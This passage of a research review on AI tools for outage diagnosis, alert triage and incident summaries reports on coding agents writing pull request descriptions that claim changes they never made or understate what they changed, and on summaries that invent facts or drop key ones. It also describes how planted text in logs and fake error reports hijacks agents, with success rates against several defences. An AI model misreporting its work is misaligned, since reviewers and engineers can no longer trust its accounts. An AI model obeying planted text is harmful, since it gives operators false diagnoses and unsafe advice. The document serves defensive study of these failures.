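To find out whether the labels make an agent less useful, Pasquini and colleagues ran Flash with GPT-4.1 on 12 AIOpsLab tasks, three times each, without any attack. It solved 18 of the 36 runs without the defence and 17 with it. They conclude that the effect is negligible, and a difference of one run could easily be chance. Sorting the runs by type of task shows how little the test can reveal:

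| Task | Runs | Solved without labels | Solved with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Locate it | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Diagnose it | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair it | 9 | 4 | 4 |

The agent never diagnosed a fault correctly even with the full text, so the test could not have detected any harm to diagnosis. The 12 tasks also involve only two kinds of fault, a wrong network port and an unregistered database user, and neither is related to what a customer typed.

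Replacing user text with a label can hide the cause of a fault, as when an odd but innocent delivery note crashes checkout. The agent could still report that the crashes all involve delivery notes, and an engineer could then read the originals. A label that also gave the text's length and the types of character in it might help. An attacker couldn't use these details to pass a sentence to the model, but they would reveal a note of 10,000 characters or one with an unexpected symbol. Pasquini and colleagues didn't test labels of this kind.

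### Where the defence can fail

The defence acts only on entries that match one of its templates, so the templates need to be complete. Pasquini and colleagues argue that the defender has the advantage here, because the shop's developers can read their own code while an attacker usually sees only the public pages. But a new release may add an error message that includes text from the customer. Until the team repeats the preparation, no template will cover that message, and it would presumably reach the agent unaltered. A stricter version could withhold every entry that matches no template, but the agent would then lose the new messages of a new release, which are often the best evidence that the release is at fault.

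Patterns can also fail on irregular text, such as a crash report that includes a long extract from the customer's request. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee every pattern will work and recommend that a person check them. Error reports sent from browsers are harder to protect because an outsider can write the whole report, so replacing everything untrusted would leave the agent with almost nothing to read.

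Other attacks don't use telemetry. A malicious tool installed for the agent can mislead it directly, and so could a false complaint in a support ticket. Even with the labels in place, an attacker can send thousands of bad requests, raise an alert and waste the team's time, although they can no longer tell the agent what to conclude.

The perfect test result therefore covers only known attacks on known entry points. Pasquini and colleagues repeated attacks they had designed for unprotected agents. An attacker who knew about the defence would look for an entry that has no template.

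### Keeping fields apart by origin

If someone is attacking the shop, the words they sent are evidence, and hiding the text also keeps that evidence from the model. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) proposes a way to let the model see it. The paper's agent investigates break-ins using a decoy, a fake storage area on Amazon's cloud that no honest user has a reason to open.

For each log record, the cloud provider itself works out the time, network address, credentials, account, storage area, type of action and any error code. The client supplies the name of the requested file and a description of its own software, and both can contain almost anything. The system sorts events into sessions using only the provider's fields, so intruders can't influence the sorting through the text they write.

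The proposal would also shorten the client-written fields and neutralise any special characters in them. Code that compares events would use only a *hash* of the text, a short value computed from it. The prompt would mark off the text and instruct the model to treat it as data, and the final report would display it in a form that can't alter the layout.

Manivannan and Alharthi have built the sorting but none of these further rules, and they haven't tested the system against planted text. They do describe a suitable test, which would measure whether the agent acts on the text, makes unintended tool calls, and includes the text word for word in the report. The report should include it because leaving out evidence is also a failure.

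The marked area is probably the weakest part, since it relies on the model to respect the boundary. Pandey and Bhujang tested something close to it. Their simplest defence put tags around each field and told GPT-4o mini that the contents were untrusted data. A second also filtered out suspicious phrases, and a third combined the tags with a fixed set of possible answers. The table shows how often planted text still led to unsafe advice:

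| Defence | False claim of authority | Imitation of the log's structure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 39% |
| Tags and a warning | 11% | 37% |
| Tags, a warning and a phrase filter | 21% | 8% |
| Tags, a warning and fixed answers | 20% | 10% |

Tags hardly affected attacks that imitated structure. The filter stopped most of those attacks, but it was less effective than tags alone against false authority. Each figure comes from 120 malicious log entries and has a margin of error of up to nine points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Across all the attacks and tasks in the study, including summaries, the average success rate fell from 26.6% without a defence to 11.8% with fixed answers. This reduction is useful, but an attacker can still make repeated attempts.

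Replacing customers' text with labels is the safer choice for diagnosing outages, because their words seldom matter there and a harmful repair can do great damage. Investigators of a break-in may need the original text. A team could combine the two approaches by giving the model only labels and having ordinary code restore the original text in the finished report, clearly marked as coming from an outsider. The engineer would then see that the entry behind the diagnosis contained repair advice from a customer.

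Even when fields are separated by origin, an attacker can influence the provider's fields by choosing which action to take, how often and from which address. But the action's name comes from a fixed list, so the attacker can't use it to supply a false explanation.

### Newer models

Pasquini and colleagues' study, first released as a preprint in 2025, used versions of GPT-4o from August 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025, both several generations old by late 2026. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the attack on current models, so the 90% is not an estimate of today's risk. The attack failed in 16% of trials on GPT-4.1 and 4% on GPT-4o, which suggests that its success rate has fallen further since.

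Results on injection can go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang built a simple simulator from earlier research. It predicted that direct orders would make a model label 92% of malicious log entries as harmless, but GPT-4o mini labeled none of the malicious entries that way.

The closest evidence on newer models comes from other tasks. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), one model tries to manipulate another over several turns. The attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 8% of attempts, GPT-5.4 in 10% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 17%, but results varied widely between scenarios. One scenario tested whether a model would accept a claim from someone with no authority to make it, such as a forged change to reviewers' scores inside an author's reply. In a later round, Gemini accepted such claims in 47 of 60 attempts, GPT-5.4 in one and Opus in none. When the task was to protect a secret, Opus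 did worst, revealing it in 38 of 60 attempts. A model's average security score is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle a planted root cause.

Current tools still act on text in error reports. The security company Tenet used Sentry's public key to submit fake error reports, and coding agents ran the attacker's code when developers asked them to fix the errors. The agents did so even when told to ignore such instructions, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* lists Claude Code and Cursor among the vulnerable agents. The test planted commands rather than a false diagnosis, so it doesn't provide a success rate for AIOpsDoom.

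Even a much lower rate would still be a problem, because failed requests take an attacker almost no effort to send. With a success rate of 10%, ten independent attempts would give the attacker a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that has rejected a text once will probably reject it again. But the attacker can reword the text, and the agent may start afresh with every new alert.

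## Checking a diagnosis before acting on it

The same few checks can expose a false cause whether it comes from bad reasoning, missing data or planted text. It makes sense to start with the checks that only involve reading, since they take little effort, and leave the one that changes the running system until last.

Suppose the web shop's checkout is timing out because the morning's release has been filling the payment service's memory since 09:00. At 15:10, the shop's agent incorrectly reports, "A burst of customer traffic at 14:30 overloaded the payment service, so checkout is timing out."

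### Six checks

The engineer first *opens the cited records*. She runs the traffic query herself and finds that traffic did rise by a fifth at 14:30, so the agent didn't invent the burst. She also needs to know whether each query worked. Meta's Diviner labels every result as data, a valid empty result, an invalid or refused request, or a failure such as a timeout. Ghosh and colleagues let an empty result count against a hypothesis only if it is valid, and only for the service and period that the query covered. Citing evidence doesn't guarantee that it supports the claim. Diviner must cite evidence for its claims, but it averages 80% on a score for how well they follow from that evidence.

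A genuine record may also just repeat an earlier diagnosis. *The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026) describes CoreSec, a rule-based system without a language model that finds faulty switches and cables in the network of Microsoft's Azure cloud. When an early version diagnosed a switch as faulty, a neighbouring service included that diagnosis in its health summary, and CoreSec then treated the summary as evidence against the same switch in the next incident. In some cases this hid unrelated failures for hours. The engineer should therefore find out where each record came from, because a line copied from an old incident review is only a past diagnosis, and a line that contains a customer's delivery note may be an attack.

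Next, she *checks the order of events*, comparing the suspected cause with the earliest symptom. The burst came half an hour before the first timeout, but the payment service's memory was already about 90% full when the burst began. This is a serious objection to the diagnosis, although the burst could still have made a weakened service fail. If the records come from different machines, she also has to check that their clocks agree.

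She then *traces the path* from the cause to the symptom. A trace of one slow order shows checkout waiting three seconds for payment. This confirms the last step in the path, but the release would explain the wait just as well as the burst would. The check is most useful when a step is missing, because the stated cause could then have produced the symptom only by another route.

The fourth check is to *look for other effects* the cause should have had. A burst large enough to overload payment should also have slowed the product pages, but they are as fast as usual. This resembles the forward verification used to build OpenRCA 2.0, except that the engineer starts from a suspected cause instead of a known one.

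CoreSec automates a similar check. It flags a large switch as faulty only if at least two-thirds of the smaller switches connected to it look unhealthy, for example 35 out of 48. A threshold of one half flagged switches wrongly, while three-quarters delayed the diagnosis when data arrived slowly. The rule still misses a failed switch if too few of the smaller ones report trouble within CoreSec's 16-minute window. A missing effect is therefore good evidence against a cause only if the effect should have been visible by the time of the check.

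To *test a rival cause*, the engineer looks for an observation that fits only one of two explanations. She suspects the release rather than the burst of traffic. Yesterday's lunchtime peak, when the old version of payment was running, brought more traffic than today's burst, but memory use stayed at 11%. If traffic alone could fill the memory, it should have done so then. This observation fits only the release, whereas the agent's original evidence fitted both explanations.

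Finally, she can *make a small, reversible change*. *Grounded or Guessing?* (Riddell, 2026) distinguishes root cause analysis from debugging, in which engineers often rerun a program to reproduce the fault. A small change during an incident is closer to debugging because it produces new evidence.

If the shop runs three copies of the payment service, she can return one to the old version. This also restarts the copy and clears its memory, so it would look healthier whatever the cause. For comparison, she restarts a second copy but leaves it on the new version. If the release is the cause, the second copy's memory use should rise at the morning's rate, about 5 percentage points in 20 minutes, while the first copy's stays level. If both rise equally, the release is probably not the cause. The shop can take orders in the meantime because both restarts free up memory.

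### How much a passed check is worth

Suppose 25% of a tool's diagnoses are correct, which is about the best result on ORCA-bench's medium tasks. Suppose also that a check passes 90% of the correct diagnoses and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 400 diagnoses, 100 are correct and 90 of those pass. Of the 300 wrong ones, 60 pass. So 90 of the 150 diagnoses that pass are correct, or 60%.

The same calculation is shorter in odds, the ratio of correct to wrong diagnoses:

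odds after = odds before × (share of correct that pass ÷ share of wrong that pass)

Here that is 1/3 × 0.90/0.20 = 1.5, or three correct diagnoses for every two wrong ones. A stricter check might pass only 5% of the wrong diagnoses but also only 70% of the correct ones:

| Check | Correct diagnoses that pass, of 100 | Wrong diagnoses that pass, of 300 | Correct among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
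| None | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| Ordinary | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| Strict | 70 | 15 | 82% |
| Two ordinary checks, independent | 81 | 12 | 87% |

The strict check stops 45 more wrong diagnoses than the ordinary one, but it also rejects 20 more correct ones. Gaikwad and Pandey report that Azure's operators take about twenty minutes to disprove a confident wrong answer. The strict check therefore saves 900 minutes, and it is worth using if each extra rejection of a correct diagnosis wastes less than 45 minutes. If acting on a wrong diagnosis could delete data, the team should accept many more rejections of correct ones.

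Two ordinary checks do better than the strict one on both counts, but only if a wrong diagnosis that passes the first is no more likely than any other wrong diagnosis to pass the second. Opening the traffic record and reading its timestamp are not independent, because a single planted or misdated line could let a wrong diagnosis pass both. Comparing the two restarted copies is a more independent check because it uses data that didn't exist when the agent wrote its report.

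The tool's accuracy before the check matters as much as the check itself. If the tool is right 45% of the time, the ordinary check raises that to 79%. Ghosh and colleagues found that Diviner named the exact cause in 55% of incidents caused by infrastructure, hardware and network faults, 30% of those caused by memory leaks and other exhausted resources, and 25% of those caused by experimental rollouts. They grouped the incidents by actual cause, which an engineer doesn't know during an outage. To get a starting accuracy it could use, a team would have to group its own incident records by the cause the tool stated.

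A rejected diagnosis can still contain a useful lead. Diviner gave investigators a useful direction in 60% of scored cases, so in at least 15% it helped without naming the exact cause. In the shop, the agent correctly placed the problem in payment, even though it was wrong about the burst.

### Stated confidence

Some tools attach a confidence to each diagnosis, such as 90%. A team can check these numbers by collecting past diagnoses whose causes it has since confirmed, grouping them by stated confidence, and counting how many in each group were correct. The tool is *calibrated* if the share of correct diagnoses in each group matches the stated confidence. If only 20 of the 50 diagnoses marked 90% were correct, the engineer should read "90%" as about 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 points.

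An uncalibrated number can still be useful for ranking. If the same tool was right in only 5 of the 50 cases in which it reported 60% confidence, the engineer would have good reason to investigate the 90% diagnoses first, although she couldn't rely on either number as a probability. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three methods of asking agents for their confidence and found that the scores helped to separate successes from failures but were consistently too high. The paper suggests that an agent that has already committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticising it.

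In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. Estimates made before the task, with less information, tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. Calibration was best when the prompt told the agent to look for bugs. An incident team could similarly ask what is wrong with a diagnosis instead of how likely it is to be right.

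Neither study tested outage diagnosis, where there is little evidence. *PACE-LM* (2023) addressed calibrated confidence estimates for GPT-4's diagnoses of cloud incidents, but GPT-4 is now several generations old. Diviner, a newer system, marks each hypothesis as supported, refuted or unresolved and gives its findings a confidence level. Meta scores Diviner on whether it identifies the exact cause, points in a useful direction and supports its findings with evidence, but these scores don't measure how often diagnoses at a given confidence level are right. A team that wants to use a tool's stated confidence will probably have to track that itself.

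### Declining to answer

A tool can also abstain, meaning that it declines to name a cause. Suppose a correct diagnosis saves *b* minutes and a wrong one wastes *c*. Answering is worthwhile on average if the chance *p* of being right satisfies

p > c / (b + c)

If a correct answer saves 30 minutes and a wrong one wastes 20, the tool should answer only when its chance of being right is above 40%. A tool that is right 25% of the time overall should therefore abstain often, unless it can identify the cases it is more likely to get right. OpenRCA's scoring encourages guessing instead. Zhao and colleagues propose rewarding abstention when decisive evidence is missing, and penalising an unsupported attempt to change the system more heavily than an unnecessary query.

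CoreSec provides the most extensive record of abstention. It gives each data source a defined role, abstaining if an essential source is missing but accepting certain other signals as enough on their own for a diagnosis. Noisy measurements have two thresholds, and a value between them counts neither for nor against a fault. CoreSec repeats the analysis as data arrive and stops after 16 minutes if the evidence is still insufficient.

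Gaikwad and Pandey report on more than 700,000 incidents over three years. The previous system always named a culprit and was wrong 18–22% of the time. CoreSec can decline to name one, and it wrongly names a culprit less than 1% of the time. Its abstentions have fallen from 10% of incidents to 1.5%, mainly because engineers added data sources to fill the gaps. Missing or outdated data caused about 60% of the abstentions, and conflicting signals about 39%.

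These results probably overstate CoreSec's accuracy somewhat. Engineers could see its verdict when they wrote the incident reviews that served as the correct answers, and Gaikwad and Pandey acknowledge that they did no blind evaluation. They also report about 700 wrong repairs triggered, although reviews corrected only about four of CoreSec's verdicts a year. One explanation is that reviewers rarely overturned a verdict they had already seen. Still, the drop from around 20% is too large for this bias to explain easily, and customer complaints about wrong attributions fell by 40%.

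Not all of this would transfer to a web shop. A data centre's network has a regular structure and a limited set of parts that can fail, so engineers can decide in advance which evidence is essential. A web shop's next release may fail in a way that nobody has written a rule for. The way CoreSec reports an abstention would transfer more easily. When it abstains, it lists the sources without fresh data and the components with partial signs of trouble, so the engineer knows where to look.

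A bare "no answer" can mislead people. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025) tested clinicians with a medical AI that sometimes withheld its prediction. The 181 who had never used such a tool in practice were 12 percentage points less accurate with an AI that always gave a prediction than when they worked alone. Letting the AI abstain recovered only 3 of those points, and their rate of missed cases was still 13 points higher than when they worked alone. The 78 experienced users recovered all of the 9 points they had lost, and their rate of missed cases was only 2 points higher. Some of the newcomers may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that nothing was wrong. When an incident tool gives no diagnosis, it should therefore state that it has not ruled anything out.

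### When two runs agree

If running the agent again or asking a different model produces the same diagnosis, the agreement is strong evidence only if the second attempt rarely repeats wrong diagnoses. Suppose a second model repeats 90% of the correct diagnoses. By the odds formula, agreement would raise the chance of being right from 25% to 75% if the model repeated only 10% of the wrong ones, but only to 33% if it repeated 60% of them.

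Studies from other fields suggest that models share many of their mistakes:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on two large collections of test results. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection and 60% in the other, about double the baseline or more. More accurate models had more errors in common.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.
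- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had models estimate quantities. Averaging 15 models with independent errors would have cut their typical bias by a factor of nearly four. On one set of questions, it didn't cut the bias at all.

The estimation study also helps explain why repeated runs of one model are weak evidence. Each estimate contains random error, which averages out, and an error specific to the question, which recurs every time. In the shop, a second run may correct a slip such as misreading 97% used as 97% free. It won't help if a filter has removed the memory readings from the log, because every run and every model that reads that log will be missing the same evidence. A planted delivery note would also reach every run and every model.

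A second investigation of an incident is worth more if it uses different data from the first. For example, one agent could work from logs and another from only metrics and release records, and neither should see the other's conclusion. If they disagree, at least one answer must be wrong or incomplete, and the engineer can look for the evidence on which they differ.

### Engineers with an AI assistant

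These checks only help if someone does them. An ideal study of whether engineers catch wrong diagnoses would give them a mix of correct and incorrect ones, time their work, and count how many of the incorrect ones they accept. Studies of incident work so far have measured only some of this.

*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes a 17-week study of eight on-call engineers at Amazon Web Services. An agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet commented on 232 incident tickets, typically within 36 seconds. The engineers said it helped them resolve problems faster, and praised it for that. But the weekly figures suggest that tickets raised by automatic alarms stayed open for an average of about 4.2 days in the first phase and 4.7 in the second. The study had no comparison group, and the ticketing system didn't record the time to diagnosis,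 which D'Antonio and Xie wish they had measured. They also give no count of how often an engineer followed a wrong suggestion.

*Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) asked practitioners to rate AI reports on failed tests. It did not time manual work, and it had no independently confirmed causes, so its ratings show only how correct the reports seemed. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) compared programmers with and without a language model. The model seemed to help somewhat with easier tasks, but the data on time were inconclusive. The paper conjectures that programmers who knew the language very well benefited most, perhaps because they could spot bad suggestions.

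*Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) describes a study design that would suit incident work. Developers choose repairs for faulty AI models in four scenarios. In two they see only the logs and outputs, and in the other two they also see a tool's diagnosis. In three of the four scenarios, the tool identifies the right category of fault but the wrong root cause. A similar study of incident work could measure whether such a diagnosis leads engineers to the wrong repair.

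### Experts given wrong advice

The best controlled evidence on automation bias comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

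| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases after 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group chose the right diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the group with sound advice. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the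 gap on those cases was about 29 points, twice the overall gap. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether partly wrong advice was worse than none.

Other studies report much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 7% isn't comparable with the radiologists' results because the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right. The AI's advice corrected a mistake in another 29 assessments, so more than half of the changes made to follow the AI were for the worse. Time pressure made the errors caused by wrong advice more severe but not more frequent.

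People also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Participants switched to follow incorrect advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other, and in both samples they rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. In an incident, rejecting a correct diagnosis would mean extra time searching for a cause the tool had already found.

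How strongly these effects would appear in incident work is uncertain. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. The evidence for it was much weaker when experts did the kind of task they do in their jobs, which suggests that on-call engineers would be less prone to it. However, the radiologists and physicians were also experts doing familiar kinds of tasks, and their errors were large.

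Unlike these participants, engineers can query more data, ask a colleague, and see whether a change works. But they may be tired, customers are waiting, and a multi-hop fault can take far longer to check than a mammogram. Diagnostic tools are also wrong more often than the simulated AI in the mammogram study, which may make engineers more sceptical once they have seen enough failures. The medical studies therefore suggest that engineers will accept some wrong diagnoses they could have caught, and fewer as they gain experience, but they don't show how often this will happen during outages.

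### Do people approve without reading?

In his conference slides, *AI Agents for Incident Response*, Budichenko claims without a source that human review "doesn't work" because people rubber-stamp AI suggestions. Evidence on how people handle AI agents' requests for permission to act is mixed. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of surveyed software practitioners believed that they read such requests carefully, and the paper cites a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of them. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may be reasonable. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who relied on approval prompts alone were shown actions that went beyond the agent's task. They allowed 40.3% of them and refused the rest.

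The claim is therefore too strong as a general statement. It also leaves out part of the problem, because the radiologists had to examine each mammogram to rate it and still often gave the wrong rating. Telling engineers to read more carefully may not help much.

Making the checks easier is more promising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-suggested labels and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, but reduced it when verifying the AI's answer was easier than solving the task alone. These findings suggest that a link to the exact query and time range would help users of an incident tool more than another paragraph of reasoning.

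The same research found that people relied less on wrong advice when they had to make their own decision before seeing it. Before opening the agent's report, an on-call engineer can take a minute to write down the component she suspects and one observation that would change her mind. At night, with an unfamiliar service, she may not suspect any component yet, but she can still list the recent changes and dependencies she wants to rule out, then check whether the report covers them.

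## Triaging alerts and summarising incidents and risks

The engineer in the previous section could open the records behind a diagnosis, but many people who rely on these tools see only a short text, such as a handover note for the next shift or the description of a diff. In triage, they may not see an alert at all because the tool has already closed it.

### Four errors in one summary

Suppose the web shop's payment service has filled its memory again, and the engineer on call has restarted it. The incident record for that afternoon contains five entries:

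```
15:00  Calls from checkout to payment time out
15:20  Payment restarted with memory at 11%, checkout recovers
15:40  Payment memory at 16%
15:45  On-call note: this morning's release may be the cause, not confirmed
15:50  Severity high. No new payment releases until the cause is known
```

A model summarises the record for the evening shift: "Checkout timed out at 15:00 because of this morning's payment release. A database alert at 15:05 confirmed the fault. The on-call engineer restarted payment and checkout recovered. The team should be careful with further payment releases."

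| Error | Summary | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | A database alert at 15:05 | No such alert |
| Omitted fact | Nothing about memory after the restart | Memory rose from 11% to 16% in 20 minutes |
| Softened judgement | "Be careful" with further releases | No new releases until the cause is known |
| Guess restated as a finding | "Because of" the release | The release "may be" the cause |

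The release was the cause, so the restated guess happens to be true. *FaithBench* (2024), a test of model-written summaries, separates two meanings of hallucination: text that conflicts with what is known about the world, and text that doesn't follow from its source. The restated guess is a hallucination only in the second sense. Even so, the evening engineer now has no reason to test the release, and the next guess that a model presents as a finding may be wrong.

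The omission does the most harm here because the evening shift thinks the incident is over, while memory is still climbing as fast as it did in the morning. The service will run out of memory again at around 21:20, about six hours after the restart.

Omission is also the hardest of the four errors to notice from the summary alone. A careful reader could check for the other three by searching for the database alert, asking who confirmed the cause, and looking up what the team had decided about releases. Each of these checks starts from a phrase in the summary, but nothing in the summary would prompt her to look for the missing memory reading. She would have no reason to suspect a gap, since any summary leaves out most of the record. To find the omission, she would have to read the whole record, which would remove most of the benefit of having a summary.

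### Errors and time saved in incident summaries

*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* describes experiments with 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that models wrote on their own left out critical details in 35% of cases and contained factual errors in 42%. Some summaries may have had both faults, so between 42% and 77% had at least one.

Google (2024) estimated that its staff needed nearly an hour to write a thorough summary of a security or privacy incident. With generative AI, they wrote summaries 51% faster, which would save roughly half an hour per summary. Google reports that the quality also improved.

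A checker can look up every fact in a short summary within half an hour. Checking for omissions takes longer, unless the checker worked on the incident and can spot a missing fact from memory, so it makes sense for the engineer who handled the outage to approve the summary before the evening shift reads it.

Other accounts of time saved come from trade press and vendors. TechInformed's headline claim, *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*, is about triage. Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* covers a single incident, in which the company's own product found the cause 3.5 times faster. These figures don't measure error rates, because a tool that closes an alert in one minute instead of 30 saves the same amount of time whether or not the alert was real.

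Huntress, a security company, uses an agent called Athena to investigate alerts and write incident reports. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Athena's low-confidence findings go to human analysts. This should catch some errors, but a wrong finding with high stated confidence would not be sent to them, and agents' stated confidence tends to be too high.

### Descriptions of code changes

Coding agents now write diffs and also the descriptions that reviewers read first. A diff submitted together with its description is called a *pull request*. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 of them from five agents. They gave each description a score for how well it matched the code:

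score = 0.3 × length + 0.4 × files + 0.3 × task

Each part runs from 0 to 1. The first measures whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed, the second whether the kinds of file it mentions changed, and the third whether its wording fits the type of task. A description that claims new tests when no test file changed could lose the second part's entire 0.4, leaving at most 0.6, just under the 0.61 threshold for a bad mismatch.

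By this measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) badly mismatched the code. In a set of 600 pull requests that two researchers labelled by hand, 74% of the descriptions the score flagged were real mismatches, but it flagged only 55% of all the real mismatches. If both rates held for the whole collection, the true share would be about 2.4%. This estimate is rough because the 600 were not a simple random sample, and it excludes descriptions that were only partly wrong.

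Gong and colleagues then classified 432 partly or badly mismatched descriptions by hand. The most common fault, found in 45.4% of them, was claiming a change that the agent had not made. Another 22.0% understated the scope of the change, and 18.8% contained only placeholder or generic text.

Descriptions that understate the scope of a change matter most for the release decision. In the shop, an agent might have described the faulty payment diff as "Speeds up payment by keeping customer records in memory". This is true, but it omits that nothing limits the number of records, which a reviewer would want to know. The score would probably not flag this description, since its length, files and task all fit.

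Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with bad mismatches between description and code, and 80.0% of the others. This gap is weak evidence that reviewers usually notice misleading descriptions, because GitHub Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 pull requests with bad mismatches, and reviewers accepted only 8 of those 234. Without Copilot, the published figures imply acceptance rates of about 62% and 82%, a much smaller gap. Three-quarters of Copilot's classified mismatches claimed changes it had not made, so some of its pull requests may have failed simply because they contained little or no code.

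Two other comparisons are more favourable to the agents. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents described single commits (the individual steps in a change) better than people did, though people were better at summarising the whole pull request. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) concluded that agents' descriptions were generally consistent with the code. Their descriptions averaged 0.94 on one measure of similarity in meaning, about the same as people's.

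The similarity result is weak evidence of accuracy because a false sentence about refunds still closely resembles code about refunds. When Gong and colleagues tried this kind of similarity measure with a different model, it flagged 60% of all pull requests, and only 8% of its warnings in the hand-labelled set were correct.

### Labelling by hand

Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, checked generated text against the code by hand. The text came from three small models they had fine-tuned for the task, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 14.2% to 21.6% of commit messages contained hallucinations, as did 42.8% to 47.0% of review comments, which are meant to point out problems. In one case, the model described a fix for version 3 of a protocol, but the code added support for versions below 3.

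The two labellers found these errors hard to agree on. Their agreement in the first practice round was only 0.30 to 0.36 on the kappa scale, and it reached 0.96 or more only after they discussed their disagreements. For two of the models, they marked over 40% of review comments as "unsure", often because the comment referred to something outside the diff. The labels also don't measure omission, so a message that accurately described only one of two changes would presumably have counted as plausible.

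Automatic hallucination detectors did poorly. Liu and colleagues measured how well each one ranked hallucinated text above text without hallucinations, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best single detector scored 0.57 on review comments and 0.62 on commit messages. Combining several detectors raised the scores to 0.69 and 0.75, which might help a team decide what to read first but isn't good enough to replace reading.

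Release notes summarise many changes at once. Meng, Ren and Visser (2025), in *ReleaseEval*, had three experts rate 100 notes per type of input, all written by a small model, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Input to the model | Completeness | Clarity | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages | 3.83 | 3.59 | 4.23 |
| Commit messages with their branching history | 4.02 | 3.68 | 4.23 |
| The code changes themselves | 3.65 | 2.79 | 4.18 |

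In a separate sample, experts gave the projects' own published notes 3.85 for completeness, so the model left out about as much as those notes did. The organisation scores are more worrying because they hardly changed when clarity fell sharply, so a tidy layout doesn't show that the content is sound.

One published example also shows how a format can lead a model to invent details. The original note credits each change to a contributor and ends with the version number, 8.14.4. The model's note, written from commit messages, has the same layout but credits several changes to the wrong people and gives the version as 8.23.3. The experts did not rate invented facts like these separately.

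### Summaries of attacks

The errors discussed so far were unintentional, but in security work the person described in the log may want the summary to be wrong. A *security operations centre* (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) explains that junior analysts in a SOC triage the alerts, setting aside false alarms and passing the rest to more experienced colleagues. There are usually far too many alerts, so a model that sorts and summarises them is attractive.

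In a May 2026 study, Pandey and Bhujang had GPT-4o mini label log entries as malicious or benign, summarise them, and advise on responding to attacks. They combined these three tasks with four kinds of planted text and four levels of defence, for 48 conditions. Each condition had 200 artificial log entries, of which 120 recorded attacks and carried the planted text. The planted text led the model to give unsafe advice on responding to attacks.

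Two of the four kinds of text almost never worked: direct orders to ignore instructions, and orders made to look like encoded data. The other two were false claims of authority and imitations of the log's structure. The table shows how often these two succeeded in labelling and summarising:

| Defence | Labels: false authority | Labels: imitated log | Summaries: false authority | Summaries: imitated log |
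|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 17% | 49% | 96% |
| Tags and a warning | 15% | 17% | 44% | 75% |
| Tags, a warning and a phrase filter | 22% | 22% | 35% | 27% |
| Tags, a warning and fixed answers | 33% | 16% | 24% | 38% |

A false label means the model classified an attack as benign. A summary counted as altered if it accepted the planted instruction, left out the attack, or described the activity as harmless despite contrary evidence in the log.

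Limiting the model to fixed answers is the strictest of the defences, yet imitated log structure still altered 38% of summaries. The limit applies only after the model has read the planted text, so the model can still return the most reassuring of the permitted answers. The phrase filter removes some of the planted text before the model reads it and did somewhat better here, with 27% of summaries altered.

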